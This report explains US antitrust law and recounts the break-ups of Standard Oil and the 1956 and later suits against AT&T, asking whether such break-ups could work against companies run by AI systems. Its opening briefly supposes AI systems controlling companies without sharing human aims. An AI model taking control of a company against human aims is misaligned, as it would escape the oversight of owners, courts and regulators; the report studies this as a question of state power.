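# Antitrust break-ups of entrenched monopolies, and whether they could work against AI-controlled companies

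## What an antitrust break-up is and what it requires

An antitrust break-up divides one company into separately owned companies, by court order or settlement, under the laws that protect competition. Most of the historical cases are American. The US government split the oil company Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone company AT&T in 1984. In 2000 it won an order to split the software company Microsoft, but an appeals court threw that order out a year later. These cases bear on whether a state can still take apart a private power that has become dominant.

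AI systems do a growing share of the work inside companies, and they could eventually make a company's decisions, whoever legally owns it. This report calls such a company an AI-controlled entity. If its AI systems did not share human aims, would the law and pressures behind earlier break-ups still work on it? The answer depends on what made those break-ups possible, which requires some legal terms to explain.

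### What the Sherman Act forbids

The American cases rest on the Sherman Act of 1890, which passed 51 to 1 in the Senate and 242 to 0 in the House. At the time, trusts dominated several major industries. In a trust, stockholders in several companies handed their shares to one set of trustees, who ran the companies together and paid out the combined profits. The National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)* reproduces the full text, which has eight short sections.

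Section 1 outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. The Supreme Court decided long ago that this covers only unreasonable restraints, according to the antitrust guide published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Read literally, the section would outlaw even a partnership between two people.

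Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it a crime for any person to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of interstate or foreign trade, even without an agreement with anyone else. The original penalty was a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 8 defines "person" to include corporations and associations, so a company can be the offender.

Congress never defined monopoly, so the courts have had to. They start from monopoly power, the power to raise prices or exclude competitors in a particular market. Judges can't observe that power directly and instead infer it from how concentrated the market is, how easily new firms can enter, how far prices exceed costs and how much the company earns on its capital, according to the economist Robert Crandall's *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001). Much depends on how broadly they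 define the market. In 1956 the Supreme Court cleared the chemical company du Pont of monopolizing cellophane because the Court counted other flexible wrappings as part of the same market. Monopoly power generally also has to last more than a brief period, according to *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report by the U.S. Department of Justice. The department withdrew it in 2009, but on this point the report only restated the case law.

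Having monopoly power is legal, but monopolization is an offence under Section 2. The offence has two parts, which the Department of Justice quotes from the Supreme Court. The company must have monopoly power, and it must have gained or kept that power wilfully, rather than by growing through a better product, business skill or historical accident. A company therefore doesn't commit the offence just by winning a whole market because customers prefer its product, or by frightening people with its size. To divide a company under Section 2, a government must first show that the company shut rivals out.

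Section 4 gives federal courts the power to "prevent and restrain" violations and makes government attorneys responsible for bringing the suits. Circuit courts held this power at first, and district courts have held it since 1911, as Justia's *2020 US Code* notes. The suits are in equity, meaning civil cases in which a judge orders someone to do or stop doing something. Section 4 doesn't mention dividing a company, but judges have interpreted its general wording as allowing them to do so. They have kept wide discretion over how to use that power, though they may not use it to punish. In its contribution to the OECD's *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022), the US government describes the aim of a civil remedy as reopening a market that the defendant has closed, and it treats punishment as a matter for criminal cases.

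### Ways to divide a company, and ways to leave it whole

A behavioural remedy sets rules for what a company must or must not do but leaves it in one piece. In 2006, for example, a court barred Dentsply, a maker of artificial teeth, from requiring exclusivity from the dealers who sold its products. A structural remedy changes what the company owns, usually through divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of some part of it. A sale transfers the part to new owners, while a spin-off gives shares in it to the company's existing stockholders, who at first own both pieces. Standard Oil's stockholders received their shares in the separate companies this way.

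As a middle option, a court can make a company license its patents to rivals, which leaves the company whole but gives them access to part of what protected it from competition.

A break-up can divide a company horizontally or vertically. Horizontal division creates several companies in the same kind of business, as when the Standard Oil decree produced 34 companies. Vertical division separates stages of production, as when the big film distributors had to give up their theatre chains after the Paramount case of 1948. The AT&T break-up did both, separating long-distance service from local service and then splitting the local business among seven regional companies. Each of the seven began with a monopoly in its own territory, which shows that horizontal division does not by itself produce companies that compete for the same customers.

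AT&T was broken up through a consent decree, a settlement that a court adopts as its order and can enforce. The judge must first find that the settlement serves the public interest. After that it works much like a contract, except that the court can often step in to settle disputes, as the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains in The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust Remedies After Google*. Structural remedies can still need supervision, though people often recommend them because they need less of it than behavioural ones. Crandall reports that the companies bound by the AT&T decree asked the court for 35 to 40 exemptions a year in its first eight years, and that by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old.

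Fines, price regulation, blocked mergers and nationalisation look like break-ups but are not. A fine leaves the company intact. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping-comparison service, and Google kept both the service and the search engine. (American agencies cannot impose civil fines for monopolization, according to the Department of Justice.) Price regulation accepts the monopoly and limits what it may charge, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did with AT&T's long-distance service for decades. Blocking a merger keeps separate companies separate. The Supreme Court did roughly that in 1904 when it struck down the combination of two railroads, the Northern Pacific and the Great Northern, though the case was close to a break-up because the owners had already joined them under a holding company. Nationalisation changes the owner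 and may well enlarge the monopoly. When Britain took its coal mines into public ownership in 1947, a single public board replaced hundreds of private companies.

### How rare break-ups are

Crandall went through more than 4,000 entries in a commercial digest of antitrust cases from 1890 to 1996. He kept the monopolization cases that the federal government had won or settled and for which he had enough information.

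| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| All monopolization cases won or settled | 423 |
| Criminal cases, all ending in fines | 87 |
| Civil cases | 336 |
| Civil cases with behavioural remedies | 172 |
| Civil cases with compulsory licensing | 69 |
| Civil cases with structural remedies | 95 |
| Structural: limits on lines of business | 32 |
| Structural: divestiture or dissolution | 63 |

Even the 63 cases at the bottom of the table make the record of break-ups look better than it is. In 43 of them, the defendants had coordinated prices or divided up markets, and the remedy was often to dissolve the organization they had used to do it. These cases include a barbers' supply dealers' association and a florists' association. Dissolving such an association leaves each member's business intact. Another 17 cases involved mergers and acquisitions, where a court can often identify where the parts were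 originally joined.

That leaves three cases in which a court order or settlement divided a single firm that had become dominant without mergers or conspiracy: IBM (sued in 1952), the Kansas City Star newspaper (1953) and AT&T (1974). Crandall adds the United Shoe Machinery company. The trial judge refused to divide it, partly because it had only one plant, but it had to spin off some assets 15 years later. In his summary, Crandall counts "four or five" cases in total. Four out of 336 is a little over 1 percent, and the 336 exclude cases the government lost. Crandall lists Standard Oil separately, under coordination between firms, because the trust had bound many companies together.

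Crandall states on his title page that he had been a consultant to Microsoft in the case then under way, and he was arguing against dividing the company. That matters most when judging his conclusion that break-ups seldom helped consumers. His count of structural cases is more reliable because he names all 95, so readers can check how he classified them.

In an earlier count, the legal scholar William Kovacic, who later chaired the FTC, found 145 federal suits against monopolies between 1890 and the late 1980s, this time including those the government lost. The government obtained substantial divestiture in 34 of them, though Kovacic says in *Failed Expectations* (1989) that he leaned towards a broad definition of it. His figure is higher than Crandall's four largely because the two classify cases differently, with Kovacic including companies built by merger, such as American Tobacco.

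Recent judges have been no more willing to order break-ups, even after the government proved monopolization in two cases against Google. In the first, over internet search, the government asked in 2025 for the sale of Google's Chrome browser, but the court ordered behavioural remedies instead (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*). The second concerned the technology that places advertisements on websites. The Justice Department and 17 states sought the sale of Google's advertising exchange and of the software publishers use to manage their ad space (Montoya, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, 2026). On 2 September 2026 the judge refused to divide the business and ordered changes to how it runs (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026).

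### Three conditions

To break up a company, the state has to do more than prove the offence. It also needs legal authority, political will and outside leverage, and a company can avoid a break-up for decades because one of these is missing.

Legal authority means a law that permits the state to divide a company, together with a court willing to apply it. In 1895 the government lost a Sherman Act case against the American Sugar Refining Company, which controlled about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining. The Supreme Court reasoned that control of manufacture was not control of trade, so the Act did not apply. Nine years later the Court ruled against the two railroads under the same Act. Since a statute alone proves little, the evidence to look for is a ruling that orders or approves the division and survives appeal.

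Political will is the readiness of those in office to start a case and pursue it until the company is broken up. A suit that asks for a break-up, money to fund it, and successors who do not drop it are better evidence of will than speeches. Richard Olney, the attorney general at the time of the sugar case, lacked it. Kovacic quotes him explaining that he had declined to prosecute under "a law I believe to be no good". Will can also run out before a case ends. The government sued IBM on 17 January 1969, three days before Lyndon Johnson left the presidency, and asked the court to split it into several companies. The case spanned five presidencies and produced more than 104,000 pages of trial transcript before the Justice Department dropped it in 1982.

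Outside leverage is pressure from outside the company that the company cannot remove. It may come from rivals, customers, regulators, a new technology or state force. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because every large company faces some pressure and most cope with it easily. A useful test is whether anyone with the means and motive to remove the pressure tried and failed. The pressure from MCI, a small company that wanted to compete with AT&T in selling long-distance calls, passes this test. By Crandall's account, the FCC itself tried in the mid-1970s to keep MCI out of ordinary long-distance service, but the courts overruled the FCC, and MCI and others went on to persuade the government to sue AT&T. A rival that AT&T could have bought, or a regulator it could have permanently won over, would not have been a source of outside leverage.

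A break-up also requires the state to be able to make the company's officers carry out the decree, with fines or jail for contempt of court if they refuse. The government never had to test the limits of that threat with Standard Oil or AT&T, because the people in charge of both companies complied.

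## Standard Oil: how the state gained the authority to dissolve a trust

In 1892, Ohio's highest court ordered Standard Oil to leave its trust, but the company's managers kept the business together by changing its legal form. They obeyed the federal decree of 1911. Between the two rulings, the difficulty was finding a government whose authority covered a company that operated in many states and could choose which of them to incorporate in.

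### How one company came to refine most of the country's oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1870. They refined crude oil into kerosene for lamps. During the 1870s the company's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent, according to *The Problem of Bigness* (2019) by the economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux.

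That rise began with a scheme by the railroads. Refiners were competing fiercely on price, and so were the railroads that carried their oil. The railroads proposed that a chosen group of refiners form an association, the South Improvement Company, to divide the oil traffic among the railroads. In return, each member would have received a rebate, meaning a discount on its own shipments, and a drawback, meaning part of the higher rates paid by refiners outside the group.

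Oil producers protested so violently that the railroads never put the plan into effect. But for several months the plan looked likely to ruin any refiner left out of it, and Rockefeller used those months to persuade the other Cleveland refiners to sell to him. He then merged secretly with refiners in other cities. Standard was soon a big enough shipper to demand rebates on its own, which helped it buy most of the remaining refiners.

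The U.S. Supreme Court summarized the government's charges against Standard Oil in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911). The government alleged that by 1872 Standard and its allies held all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 or 40 refineries, and that by 1882 they also controlled the pipelines available to carry crude oil from the fields to the main refining cities. Standard pumped very little crude, but a company that controls nearly all the refining has a great deal of power over crude sellers, and the Court agreed.

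Economists still argue about how much of this was unfair. An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the company. It points out that railroads have high fixed costs and gave discounts to large shippers of many goods, and that Standard saved them money by filling whole trains and leasing them tank cars it had built. The article also cites a 1958 study by the economist John McGee, who found little evidence that Standard had sold below cost to bankrupt its rivals.

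Lamoreaux relies on later work by Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, who concluded that railroad rebates did more for Standard's rise than any early advantage in efficiency. Standard's refineries were already well above the size needed to refine cheaply. Drawbacks are the hardest part to defend, because saving a railroad money doesn't explain why Standard was paid on other companies' freight. Drawbacks continued after the South Improvement Company ended. In 1888 Henry Flagler, one of Rockefeller's partners, had to explain to a congressional committee why the American Transfer Company, a Standard affiliate, had received one in 1878.

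Critics objected less to Standard's prices than to how it treated its competitors, and they feared what its money could do in politics. The price of kerosene fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents during the 1870s, which people at the time attributed to the growing supply of crude.

### The trust agreement of 1882

By the early 1880s, Rockefeller and his associates at Standard had acquired dozens of corporations, but Ohio, like most states, did not allow one corporation to own shares in another. Their lawyers used a trust to get around this restriction.

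In January 1882 the owners of forty companies, including the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, transferred their shares to nine trustees in exchange for trust certificates. The trustees voted the shares, so they could choose every company's directors, and the agreement let them appoint themselves. Because the certificates paid a share of the combined profits, an investor who had owned part of a single refinery no longer had a reason to want it to compete with the others.

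Outsiders knew almost nothing of this for six years. The journalist Ida Tarbell's history of the company describes the secrecy in a chapter that The Observatory has republished as *The Breaking Up of the Trust*. In 1880 Flagler swore that Standard owned or controlled no refineries except those at Cleveland and one at Bayonne, New Jersey. Eight years later he testified that it had bought refining firms in Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and New York in the mid-1870s.

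Standard Oil's trust agreement became public in 1888, when a New York State Senate committee demanded a copy and printed it. A U.S. House committee investigated the same year and found a gap in the antitrust law that Congress was considering. The draft targeted combinations that fixed prices or limited production. Standard's trustees swore that they did neither, and merely held shares while each company ran its own affairs. The Sherman Act, passed in 1890, explicitly named trusts.

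### Ohio wins its case, and the company leaves

Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, used the published agreement to sue Standard Oil of Ohio and asked the state's supreme court to take away its charter. Marcus Hanna, a Republican Party boss in the state, warned Watson in writing that the suit was "a great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. A later attorney general said that people had also repeatedly offered Watson bribes, a charge Lamoreaux considers difficult to substantiate. Watson carried on. (Standard gave $250,000 in 1896 to the fund Hanna raised to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president.)

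The company argued that it had never joined the trust because its shareholders had signed the agreement as private individuals dealing with their own property. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Standard Oil Co* on 2 March 1892. The trustees held 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares, and its directors held the other seven. The judges reasoned that the law treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders only for convenience, so a court can disregard the separation when shareholders use it to hide what the corporation is doing. Even if the trust had made oil cheaper, this did not help the company's case, since nothing stopped the trust from raising the price later.

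Watson got less than he had asked for. Ohio law gave the state five years to sue for forfeiture of a charter, and the court would not extend the limit merely because the state had not known about the trust agreement. The trustees had kept the agreement secret for six years, which in effect saved the charter. But the state had up to twenty years to challenge a company for using a power it did not have. The court therefore let Standard Oil of Ohio keep its charter and ordered it to withdraw from the trust.

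The trustees then announced that they were dissolving the trust. According to the later federal complaint, it controlled 84 companies at the time, and the trustees transferred its shares in 64 of them to the other 20. The trustees, their families and their associates owned most of those 20, so the same people stayed in control. Standard's lawyers defended the arrangement as the only practical one. They said that the companies formed a single business, so nobody could value each part separately, and that every certificate holder had received a proportionate interest in all of them.

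Another Ohio attorney general, Frank Monnett, returned to court in 1897 and accused the company of contempt for failing to dissolve the trust. Around the same time, the state sued to revoke the charter of the Buckeye Pipe Line Company, an Ohio company in the Standard group. The dispute was still unresolved when Monnett left office in 1900, and by then the group had moved its legal home.

New Jersey had changed its law to let a corporation own shares in other corporations anywhere. Standard already had a New Jersey company, and in January 1899 its directors amended that company's charter to let it buy and vote such shares. They raised its authorized capital from $10 million to $110 million. The company then issued about $97 million of its own stock in exchange for the shares of the other Standard companies. This made it a holding company, one whose main business is owning other companies.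 It did everything the trustees had done, with the express permission of its charter.

This protected the group from the kind of case Watson had won. A state could punish a corporation it had chartered for exceeding its powers, and it could stop an outside corporation from doing business within its borders. Ohio had won in 1892 because an Ohio corporation had exceeded its powers under Ohio law. After 1899 the shares of Standard Oil of Ohio belonged to a New Jersey corporation, and New Jersey law allowed what it was doing. Ohio could still shut down the Ohio subsidiary, which would hurt the state's own refineries and workers, but it couldn't make the parent give up a refinery in Pennsylvania. The company needed only one state willing to charter it, and that state would gain fees and taxes. Other trusts made the same move, and Lamoreaux finds that state suits against them became less common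 as a result.

### Texas, Missouri and a $29 million fine

States still sued Standard. The Cato article cites a count of 33 complaints against it between 1880 and 1911. Two of the more successful campaigns involved the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, which sold Standard's products in the Southwest.

According to the case text on FindLaw, Texas charged that Waters-Pierce had joined the trust when the trustees acquired its shares, and that its directors followed the trustees' policy. The state cancelled the company's licence, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in 1900. The head of Waters-Pierce then set up a new corporation with the same name and obtained a new licence by assuring Texas that it had no connection with Standard, although Standard still owned more than two-thirds of the shares. Texas sued again, and in 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld penalties of more than $1.6 million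 and an order expelling the company from the state.

Missouri sued Waters-Pierce, Standard Oil of Indiana, and the Republic Oil Company, which had posed as an independent competitor. The state's supreme court found that the three had conspired to suppress competition, fined them, and ordered Standard of Indiana and Republic to leave the state. Texas and Missouri could each fine Standard and expel parts of it, but neither could divide the group, because most of it lay in other states.

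Federal fines ran into a different problem. In August 1907 Kenesaw Mountain Landis, a federal judge in Chicago, fined Standard Oil of Indiana $29,240,000 for accepting illegal rebates from a railroad. He counted 1,462 carloads as separate offences and imposed the maximum of $20,000 for each. An appeals court reversed the fine in July 1908, partly because Landis had set the amount with the wealth of the New Jersey parent in mind, although the parent was not on trial. Standard of Indiana had share capital of only $1 million, so a fine based on its own size would hardly have affected the group.

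### The federal government sues

Congress can regulate trade between states whatever a company's charter permits, so the federal government did not face Ohio's problem. The sugar ruling of 1895 had left it unclear how far the Sherman Act used that power. The railroad ruling of 1904, decided by five votes to four, was more encouraging for the government because the holding company that lost was, like Standard, a New Jersey corporation, and its charter had not protected it. But the railroads had been competitors with separate owners until shortly before that case, while Rockefeller's group had owned most of Standard's companies for decades and had created many of them.

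Public anger at Standard was growing by then, largely because of Tarbell. *McClure's* magazine published her history of the company in instalments from 1902 to 1904. Her brother William was treasurer of Pure Oil, one of Standard's chief rivals, and he gave her information and checked her drafts. She also blamed Rockefeller for ruining her father's business. The Cato article concludes from this that private grievances drove the whole case. Her family's interests are a good reason to check what she wrote, but much of it can be checked because she quoted sworn testimony and official reports. The government also did its own investigation before it sued.

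President Theodore Roosevelt ordered that investigation in 1905, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. He had championed prosecuting what he called "bad trusts", those that grew by exploiting consumers and destroying small businesses. The Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency set up in 1903 to study large companies, carried out the investigation. It reported that Standard was still receiving what amounted to railroad rebates long after Congress had outlawed them in 1887.

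The Bureau also examined Standard's claim that it had grown by being better at refining. The economist F. M. Scherer summarizes its findings in *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (2011). The gap between crude and refined oil prices had narrowed most between 1866 and 1872, before Standard could have influenced it. In the early 1900s, Standard's unit costs were close to those of its larger rivals. The Bureau accepted that Standard had achieved somewhat greater economies than a number of smaller firms could have, but it attributed most of the fall in costs to the industry's general progress. Scherer himself searched the patent records for 1875 to 1899 and found that at most 12 percent of the 443 refining patents he considered had come from Standard companies.

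On 15 November 1906, in St. Louis, Missouri, the Justice Department sued the New Jersey company, about seventy other companies and partnerships, and seven men, including Rockefeller. Only one defendant, Waters-Pierce, was based in the court's district, but that was enough because Section 5 of the Sherman Act let the court summon the others from elsewhere. For the first time, a single court could give orders to the parent company, its subsidiaries and the men who ran them.

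The case outlasted Roosevelt's presidency, and the administration of his successor, William Howard Taft, continued it. The printed record came to 23 volumes and about 12,000 pages. On 20 November 1909, in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey*, four judges of the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri signed a decree finding that the company had violated both main sections of the Sherman Act. They dismissed the case against 33 of the defendant companies. Standard appealed the decree.

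### The rule of reason

Standard's lawyers told the Supreme Court that there was no combination to dissolve. The same people had owned all the companies before and after 1899, they said, so putting the shares into one corporation had not ended any competition. They added that buying a rival does not prevent anyone else from entering the trade. Even if Standard had done something unlawful, they argued, the court should forbid the conduct and let the company keep its property. The government's lawyers replied that this would reward a company for monopolizing an industry quickly. It could use illegal methods until it controlled the industry, then give them up and keep the monopoly.

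The government also wanted the Court to read the Sherman Act literally, as it had done in two railroad cases in the 1890s. The Court declined in its judgment of 15 May 1911. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that because Congress had not defined restraint of trade, judges needed a standard for deciding which agreements the Act covered. He took the standard from the older common law, under which only unreasonable restraints were illegal. Lawyers call this standard the rule of reason.

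White then applied it to Standard. He reasoned that by gathering so many companies and so much capital into one corporation, the owners had created a presumption that they meant to dominate the industry by means other than normal growth. That presumption could be rebutted, so the Court turned to what they had done before and after 1899. It pointed to their acquisition of rivals and of the means of transport, to a sales system that gave each district to one Standard company and kept the others out, and to their slowness in obeying Ohio, an evasion in 1892 that had delayed the break-up by almost two decades. The Court decided that this conduct put their intention to exclude competitors beyond reasonable dispute.

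All nine justices agreed that Standard had broken the law, but John Marshall Harlan objected strongly to the rule of reason. He wrote that the Court had refused in the 1890s to read "unreasonable" into the Act and had said that only Congress could add it. Companies had pressed for the change ever since, but Congress had not made it. Harlan accused his colleagues of taking over the work of the legislature. He also thought Standard's former subsidiaries would take the ruling to mean that they could go on making agreements with one another as long as the restraint was not "undue".

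His complaint about the earlier cases is hard to answer, since White had to narrow those cases to reach his result. The rule limited the government's power to divide companies by requiring proof of how a company had behaved. But Lamoreaux argues that it also solved a problem that had made federal judges hesitate. They had worried that dissolving state-chartered corporations would take away the states' authority over corporations. Under the new rule they could act when a corporation's purpose was to restrain trade, because no state had the power to charter a corporation to break federal law.

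Sources disagree about what counts as unreasonable. The Supreme Court Historical Society describes the test as whether conduct led to higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Lamoreaux considers it a mistake to reduce the test to consumer harm. In Standard's case, White relied on what the company had done to its competitors and did not try to measure any harm to consumers.

### How the decree took the company apart

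Courts ordinarily deal with an illegal practice by forbidding it. White explained that this would not be enough here, because the holding company was itself the violation and would go on controlling the market even if it stopped every illegal practice. The Court therefore upheld the dissolution, with two changes.

The decree barred the parent, the New Jersey company, from voting its shares in the subsidiaries or influencing them in any other way, and it barred the subsidiaries from paying the parent dividends on those shares. The shares then gave the parent neither control nor income. The decree did allow the parent to distribute them to its own stockholders in proportion to their holdings, and it did so. Someone who owned 1 percent of the parent kept those original shares and received 1 percent of the parent's holding in each subsidiary on the list, including Standard Oil of California and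 the Buckeye Pipe Line Company.

The judges had clearly studied what happened in Ohio. They prohibited the defendants from putting the companies back together through trustees, certificates covering several companies at once, or transfers of property from one company to another. They also banned new agreements among the companies to fix prices, divide up output or share control. Standard's lawyers objected that this was too broad. The Union Tank Line Company, for example, owned practically all the group's tank cars, and the other companies would need to arrange to use them. The Supreme Court replied that normal, lawful contracts were still allowed.

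The Supreme Court made two changes to the decree. The first gave the company more time to dissolve. The circuit court had originally allowed thirty days, but its *Supplemental Decree* allowed six months from 21 June 1911, with the option of more. The second let the companies keep trading across state lines during the dissolution, which the original decree had prohibited. The Court made this change because a sudden halt in the supply of oil might seriously harm the public.

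The decree left 33 companies to separate from the parent, or 34 independent companies if the parent is included. Other accounts differ, mostly giving figures between 33 and 39, but the number can be worked out from the decree. It names 37 subsidiaries as parties to the illegal combination, which is probably the source of the figure of 37 in the ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*. It records shares held by the parent, directly or through another subsidiary, in 34 of them. One of the 34, Standard Oil of Iowa, had already closed, which leaves 33.

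The dissolution was simple for a company of that size. Nobody had to split a refinery or find a buyer for a pipeline, because each subsidiary already had its own charter, shares and property. Standard had bought some of these companies and set up others to suit the laws of different states. The holding company structure that had put Standard out of Ohio's reach in 1899 also let the federal court divide it into companies that already existed.

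The method was weak because the same people owned all the separated companies immediately after the break-up. Rockefeller remained a large shareholder in each, and he grew far richer over the next two years. The decree ended the parent company's legal control and relied on the ban on new agreements to keep the owners from restoring it.

### Was the monopoly already weakening?

The Cato article argues that competition was already eroding Standard Oil's dominance before the Court broke up the company. Standard had once held as much as 90 percent of the country's capacity for refining kerosene, but by 1911 its share of refining was below 70 percent. On these figures, its rivals' share had roughly tripled. Producers had found large new oil fields in Texas, where Gulf Oil and Texaco grew into serious competitors. Royal Dutch Shell entered the American market after Congress repealed a protective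 tariff in 1909.

Standard had a motive to stop the new competition, and it tried. The government charged that the company had built or bought refineries and pipelines in the new fields of California, Kansas and Oklahoma to keep its monopoly. According to the decree, it also controlled a refinery at Beaumont, Texas, near Spindletop, the field whose discovery in 1901 began the Texas boom. But it could not buy everything, and Texas was prosecuting its affiliates. The new competition was therefore outside leverage in the sense used here, because a very rich company tried to remove it and failed.

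The timing of Standard's decline weakens the argument for leaving the company to the market. By a widely repeated estimate, Standard still refined about 91 percent of the country's oil in 1904, the year before Roosevelt ordered his investigation. Most of the decline therefore seems to have come while the government was preparing and fighting its case. Standard had also dominated refining for more than twenty years before Spindletop, so anyone who relied on new competition in 1880 would have waited about two decades for it. Even after the decline, Standard held two-thirds of the national market, which is still dominant by most measures.

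It is harder to show that the new competitors helped bring about the break-up. They did not push Standard into a settlement, and the company fought until it had no court left to appeal to. Established rivals such as Pure Oil helped the government more, by supplying information and testimony. A court order that cut the parent company off from its subsidiaries' votes and dividends finally forced the division, and this time Standard could not escape by moving to another state.

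## AT&T: how outside pressure brought a monopoly to accept its own division

Unlike Standard Oil, AT&T agreed to its own break-up, on 8 January 1982, with about a month of the trial left and no verdict against it. In 1956 it had survived a similar suit intact with help from the Defense Department, which tried to protect it again in 1981. Between the two suits, competitors had emerged that AT&T could not get rid of.

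### The Bell System in 1974

AT&T was the parent of a group of companies called the Bell System. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that in 1974 the group employed one million people, about 1.1 percent of American workers, and had revenue equal to 1.7 percent of US gross domestic product. Apple's revenue in 2020 equalled 1.3 percent of US GDP, even though Apple sells worldwide and the Bell System operated only in the United States.

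| Part of the Bell System | Business | US market share | Owner from 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Operating Companies | Local telephone service | Over 85% | Seven new regional companies |
| Long Lines | Long-distance service | Over 85% | AT&T |
| Western Electric | Telephone equipment | 82% | AT&T |
| Bell Laboratories | Research | – | AT&T |

AT&T's power depended on its local companies. Running a wire to every home and office cost so much that a second company could not afford to do it. Long-distance service was different by the 1960s, because microwave radio could carry calls between towers without cable.

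Suppose a business in St. Louis wants to telephone its branch in Chicago, and a new company has built a line of radio towers between the two cities. The call still has to travel over Bell's local wires in both cities, so the towers are useless if Bell refuses to connect them. Bell can also charge the new company more than its own long-distance department pays, or take months to install the connection, and customers will conclude that the new company is expensive and unreliable. Manufacturers of answering machines had the same problem, since nobody would buy a machine they couldn't attach to the telephone line.

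AT&T had a serious argument for keeping competitors out. It charged above cost for long-distance calls, city service and business lines, and used the profits to keep local, rural and household service cheap. A newcomer could choose to build only on the busy routes between big cities, where calls cost least to carry, and undercut AT&T's prices there. AT&T called this "creamskimming" and said household bills would have to rise to make up the loss. The argument gave regulators a reason to protect the company, but it applied to every possible competitor, however efficient.

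### The first suit leaves the company whole

The Justice Department first tried to divide the Bell System in January 1949. It accused AT&T and Western Electric of monopolizing telephone equipment and asked a federal court in New Jersey to make AT&T give up Western Electric.

Little happened in court for years. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories went to see Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to seek help in getting the case suspended until the war ended, but the attorney general refused. This account comes from Judge Harold Greene's 1982 opinion in the second AT&T case, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, which drew on the findings of a House committee that had investigated the first.

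AT&T tried again after Dwight Eisenhower became president. In June 1953 its general counsel met the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, during a judicial conference at a West Virginia resort. According to the counsel's own record, Brownell said "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and added that AT&T could easily find some practices to give up without really hurting its business.

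Soon afterwards, the next defense secretary, Charles Wilson, sent Brownell a letter that AT&T had drafted, urging him to settle without separating Western Electric. Wilson warned that a separation would break up an organization that critical defense projects depended on.

The consent decree of 24 January 1956 left the Bell System intact. It kept AT&T out of every business except regulated communications, limited Western Electric to making equipment for the Bell System, and required both companies to license their patents for a reasonable fee. The judge approved it after a brief hearing, on the attorney general's recommendation. AT&T therefore could not sell computers, which its managers did not consider much of a loss at the time, according to *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. That history relies mainly on a book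 by the journalist Steve Coll.

The government had the same legal authority under the Sherman Act in 1949 as it did later, but by 1953 it lacked the political will to use it. The outsiders who intervened, including the Defense Department and the FCC, sided with AT&T. The FCC told the Justice Department that it saw no need to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

### Competitors gain a right to connect

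Until 1968, AT&T prohibited customers from attaching devices to its network unless a telephone company had supplied them. The FCC struck down the rule that year in a case about the Carterfone, a device for connecting two-way radios to telephone lines. It ruled that customers could use their own equipment and AT&T could exclude only devices that actually caused harm.

AT&T responded by requiring customers who bought equipment from someone else to connect it through a protective device that they had to rent from AT&T. Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, reviewed the government's evidence on these devices and found it credible, though AT&T had not yet finished answering it. The devices added to the cost of competing products, often arrived late and sometimes didn't fit. Bell companies did not use them when installing identical equipment that Western Electric had bought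 from the same manufacturers.

By 1971, AT&T's own engineers had worked out proposals for testing and certifying outside equipment. The company withheld its support to "buy time" to prepare for competition. The FCC eventually set up such a scheme itself, and the telephone network went on working normally.

Competition in long distance was a bigger threat to AT&T. In 1969 the FCC allowed Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) to rent businesses private lines between St. Louis and Chicago for a flat monthly fee. AT&T had to connect MCI to its local exchanges, but it kept finding ways to limit what MCI could do with the connection. For example, until the FCC ordered it to in 1974, AT&T refused to connect MCI for lines that gave a business a local number in a distant city.

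Large customers met similar obstacles. General Electric wanted to replace the national network it rented from AT&T with its own, one stage at a time. AT&T interpreted its connection rules so strictly that General Electric had to choose between renting the entire network and building all of it at once.

In 1974 MCI introduced Execunet, which let ordinary customers make long-distance calls by dialling an access code. The FCC objected that it had authorized only private lines. A federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977 and held in a second decision that AT&T had to provide the connections. AT&T then filed new charges three and a half times what MCI had been paying for practically the same connections. After negotiations, the parties settled on a rate about one and a half times the old one, effective April 1979.

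In the 1970s AT&T also asked Congress for legislation against its new competitors, according to Bruce Owen, a former Justice Department economist quoted in a collection by the Congressional Research Service (1984). Congress did not pass it. Some rivals did fail, and the government blamed AT&T for the failure of Datran, which had planned a digital data network. AT&T had marketed a competing service for two years before it was available, which discouraged investors from financing Datran. But MCI survived, and by then court rulings supported it.

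MCI put pressure on AT&T mostly through legal action, not by beating it in the market. AT&T conceded that it still took around 77 percent of long-distance revenue in 1981. MCI complained to the Justice Department, and in 1974 it brought its own antitrust suit. It won $1.8 billion, which the courts later greatly reduced. The suit could cost AT&T money, but only the government could ask a court to divide the company.

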